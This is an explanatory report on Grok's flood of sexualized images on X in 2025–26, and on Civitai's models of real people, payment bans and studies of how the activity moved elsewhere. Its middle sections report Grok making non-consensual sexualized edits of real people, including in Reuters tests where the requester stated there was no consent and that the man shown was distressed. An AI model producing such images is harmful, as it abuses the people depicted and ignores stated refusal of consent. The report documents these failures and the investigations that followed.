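Four groups or researchers tried to measure the surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and used an AI tool to classify them. The tool labeled 12,995 as sexualized, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Center then applied those shares to all 4.6 million images Grok had made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's figures.

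Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, counted people in "minimal attire". Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, analyzed a single day of posts for Bloomberg's report.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
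|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

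The first three results are more consistent than they seem. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Such women therefore account for about 43% of all the images (0.53 × 0.81), close to the *Times* figure of 41%. The Center's share is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, which would mean a total of about 7,900 images an hour, while the *Times* total works out to about 20,000. Her method may have captured only some of the posts, or the two percentages may describe different sets of images. Her comparison with other sites is still striking, since the next five averaged 79 new undressing images an hour.

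The Center's main estimate has little sampling error. With 20,000 random images, the 65% figure should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the ages are also uncertain because software estimated them from appearance.

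The larger uncertainty is what "sexualized" means. The Center's definition, as given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and images showing sexual fluids. The picture of Musk in a bikini would count, although he shared it himself, and so would a swimsuit picture of an invented woman.

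The Center didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't separate edits of real photos from images Grok generated from scratch, or tell whether anyone had agreed. The number of non-consensual edits could therefore be much lower than its total of 3 million sexualized images. If only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't agreed, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days.

The definition also leaves out some cruel pictures. One user, knowing that Mikomi had survived cancer, asked Grok to make her bald as if she had the disease. That picture wouldn't meet the definition unless her clothes were also revealing.

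### Who is responsible for the picture?

Musk mainly answered that the person who makes the request is responsible. He wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X repeated this in a statement quoted by TechSpot and said that it removes illegal content, suspends accounts and works with the police. When British ministers raised the possibility of blocking X, Musk accused the government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

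Both points have some merit. A requester who undresses a classmate in a generated image has done wrong even if the software allows it, and we don't usually blame a pencil maker for a cruel drawing. Blocking a social network would also silence millions of people who never asked Grok for anything.

The comparison with a pencil fails because Grok made each picture and posted it from its own account. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that this made it more than a passive publisher. The censorship charge is also weak. A ban on undressing strangers in photos restricts public debate very little, because X's users can still say anything they like about those strangers.

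Musk's rule also covers only illegal content. A bikini edit like Maddie's falls outside the American definition of an intimate image, so the people who requested it might have faced no consequences even if X had enforced the rule perfectly.

The 1,526 confirmed cases in the sample from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* came from 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked for images. Repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%. If X had permanently removed each user after their first case, it would have prevented an estimated 687 cases (1,526 − 839), or 45%.

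The real benefit might be larger, because the sample contains only some of each user's requests, or smaller, because people can open new accounts. Either way, suspending users would have been well worth doing, but hundreds of people would still have found sexual pictures of themselves online before X acted. A check before publication could have protected them too.

### Did the block hold?

Conger and colleagues found that after the January 14 block, Grok's public account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still dressed them in some other close-fitting clothes. The block didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

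Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters tested the chatbot soon afterward. Nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They said the people in the photos had not consented. Grok made the picture in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 attempts at the end of the month.

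The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts, a difference that size could easily be chance. xAI answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

One reporter in London uploaded a photo of a male coworker to Grok and said that he was shy, that he wouldn't like to see himself in a bikini, and that the picture would be passed around the office as a joke. Grok made the picture, and it kept producing more when the reporter added that the man had been abused as a child, and later that he had seen the pictures and was crying.

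The requester had written that there was no consent, so the difficulty of judging consent from a photo is no excuse here. To refuse, the system only had to take the message into account. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, so refusing was clearly technically possible.

In a second check from mid-January, AI Forensics found that an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it analyzed showed nudity or sexual activity (Euronews, 2026). That doesn't prove the block failed, since Grok openly offered adult content and many of the people shown may have been invented. The Reuters test is better evidence because the reporters knew who was in every photo.

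*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* covers a longer period of the public account's activity, from February 19 to March 27. Between 2.94% and 3.05% of the conversations in which Grok made an image contained a sexual or intimate fake that a user explicitly requested. The lower figure excludes users who presented themselves as the person shown. Such cases appeared throughout the period, and their share passed 6% on one day.

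The 65% and 3% shares can't be compared directly because the Center counted every revealing picture, including pictures of invented people, while this study counted only cases where Grok fulfilled an explicit request to sexualize a real person. Nobody applied the stricter definition to the January images, so according to the study, it's unclear whether the problem grew or shrank.

The requests suggest a weakness in how X wrote its rule. X's announcement used bikinis as its example, but only 5% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear. Requests for another sexualized outfit (54%) or for more revealing clothing in general (60%) were far more common, and a single request could include both. A rule against exposing more of a person's body than the original photo did would have covered most of these.

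About 81% of the people shown appeared to be women. The model that sorted them by public role classified 23% as private individuals, but that share is rough because the model matched the human reviewers only 52% of the time. The people requesters named included Billie Eilish, Donald Trump and Musk.

### The investigations

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and took proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

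In an update on October 14, 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case. It had identified that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X under specific conditions, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from harmful content without reaching a finding. Nine months after the case began, Ofcom was still gathering evidence about illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images, and hadn't issued even a provisional decision.

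In early January, a European Commission spokesperson said of Grok's adult mode, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." On January 26, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, published in November 2026, describes the opening of the investigation but mentions no outcome.

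In the United States, the first official response came mainly from the states. OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) records investigations in California and Brazil. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on January 19 that Grok had kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention. The federal duty to remove such images didn't start until May, which was too late to help the women in the January pictures.

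Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, had already sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that sexualized fakes of her and other well-known women were still online months later.

X introduced both of its main limits within a week of each other, long before any government reached a decision. Several governments were threatening action at the time, and those threats seem to have prompted the limits. But public outrage peaked in the same two weeks, and X may have been responding to that.

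### Models of real people

Civitai gave requesters a different kind of freedom by letting people share fine-tuned models, most of them LoRA add-ons. Thousands of strangers can use one person's model of an actress to generate images that no company can check.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". These models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. A second study, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804 of them, or 15%, imitated real people. The two counts were based on different labels, so their close agreement makes both more believable.

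Hawkins and colleagues manually reviewed 15,349 popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, to find out whom they depicted. About 2,080 were made to depict a real person, and 96% of those people appeared to be women. Not all of them were famous. One woman depicted by a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Downloads don't show how many images people made or whether those images were sexual. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The explicit tags probably understate what people did with the models, because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet.

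That rule covered the sample pictures on a model's page but not the model itself, so a model that could easily produce nudes was allowed if its page showed only clothed portraits. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people in it, yet it hosted almost 200 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues identified. But Civitai could enforce a ban when it looked for violations. It actively blocked and removed models for photorealistic images of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there.

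Civitai also let users pay each other to make things. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 of these paid requests, from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of women and 31 of men. Only 24 were openly explicit, but a buyer who received a model could use it for anything.

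In August 2024, Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. Civitai's system was supposed to add a notice to requests involving real people, saying that only non-sexual images were permitted. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests but only 58% of the explicit ones.

### The card companies step in

Civitai added restrictions when it was about to lose its income. It first stopped people from earning money on depictions of real people and made these harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its credit card processor and would stop taking card payments on May 23, 2025.

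The day before, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Congress had just passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the company faced pressure from both the law and payment companies that month. The company's explanation and its one-week deadline suggest that it acted when it did for financial reasons. The earlier ban on paid requests, made before the site lost its card processor, had been much weaker in practice.

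Money mattered far less to the people who made the models. Hawkins and colleagues found that the celebrity models had earned a total of about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model. Cutting off payments could therefore force the host to act without giving most uploaders a reason to stop.

Many users didn't stop after the ban. Civitai had briefly let uploaders keep access to their files, and users organized to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about one in seven of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The others may have become harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using and sharing them.

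Payment companies are also poor judges of what to ban. Civitai's new rule covered every depiction of a real person, including harmless ones, so it removed the means of making political caricatures as well as fake nudes. A payment company doesn't have to publish its reasons, hear a cartoonist's appeal, or listen to a depicted woman who wants it to act sooner. It worries mainly about its own legal risk and reputation, and in this case those concerns happened to help the women depicted.

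### Did people stop or just move?

A ban on one site can look successful while the activity continues on another. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether this happened after two events in the spring of 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, and within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

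They followed three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a method called synthetic control. They combined other kinds of pornography on each site into a mixture whose weekly activity matched that of the deepfake sections before the events. The effect in week *t* is then

effect = deepfake posts in week *t* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (posts in section *j* in week *t*)

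where the weights *w*ⱼ come from the period before the events. If the mixture predicts 1,000 posts and users make 1,300, the estimated effect is 300 extra posts. The comparison removes changes that affect the whole site, such as a holiday or a rise in visitors.

On all three sites, deepfake activity afterward was at or above the predicted level, and the increases lasted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the new law and the shutdown displaced the activity without suppressing it.

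This is the best evidence on displacement, but the growth could also have come from image generators, which were improving quickly. That would raise the number of deepfakes without affecting other pornography, so the mixture couldn't correct for it. Activity on one of the three sites had started to rise before either event, which fits this explanation. The study also didn't measure how much activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so the total across all sites might have fallen even though these three grew. Civitai's ban came in the same month, so its effects may be mixed in with the others.

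The law's removal duties hadn't started yet either, so the study shows how people reacted to a law they knew was coming. They may react differently once websites have to take images down.

### Demand, defaults and missing comparisons

A few accounts did much of the damage on each platform. One account had uploaded 975 of Civitai's celebrity models, and nine accounts made a fifth of the sexual fakes in the later sample from X. Most people in that sample who asked Grok for a picture weren't trying to undress anyone. A permissive default therefore offers little that most requesters want, while a few use it repeatedly against people who can't refuse.

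The default seems to matter for occasional requesters too. People could make sexual fakes long before Grok could edit photos, but they had to make some effort and visit a disreputable website. The number of these images on X jumped when the tool became free, easy and visible, then fell when X started charging. This suggests many people will make such a picture if it takes one sentence, but won't pay or go looking for a tool.

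Still, no one can tell from the jump and the fall how much any one change mattered. Musk's posts, the novelty of the feature and the news coverage all came within days of each other, and requesters might have tired of the joke by mid-January even without a limit. Some may also have moved to Grok's private app, where nobody outside xAI could count them.

X blocked some pictures only in countries where they were illegal, so a researcher could compare requests from those countries with requests from others, before and after January 14. If sexual images fell much more where the block applied, the block probably caused the difference. The same approach would work for comparing paying and non-paying users before and after January 8.

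Only X has the records this would require. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* was denied access to X's public data after a request in late 2025 under a European law meant to help outsiders study such risks.
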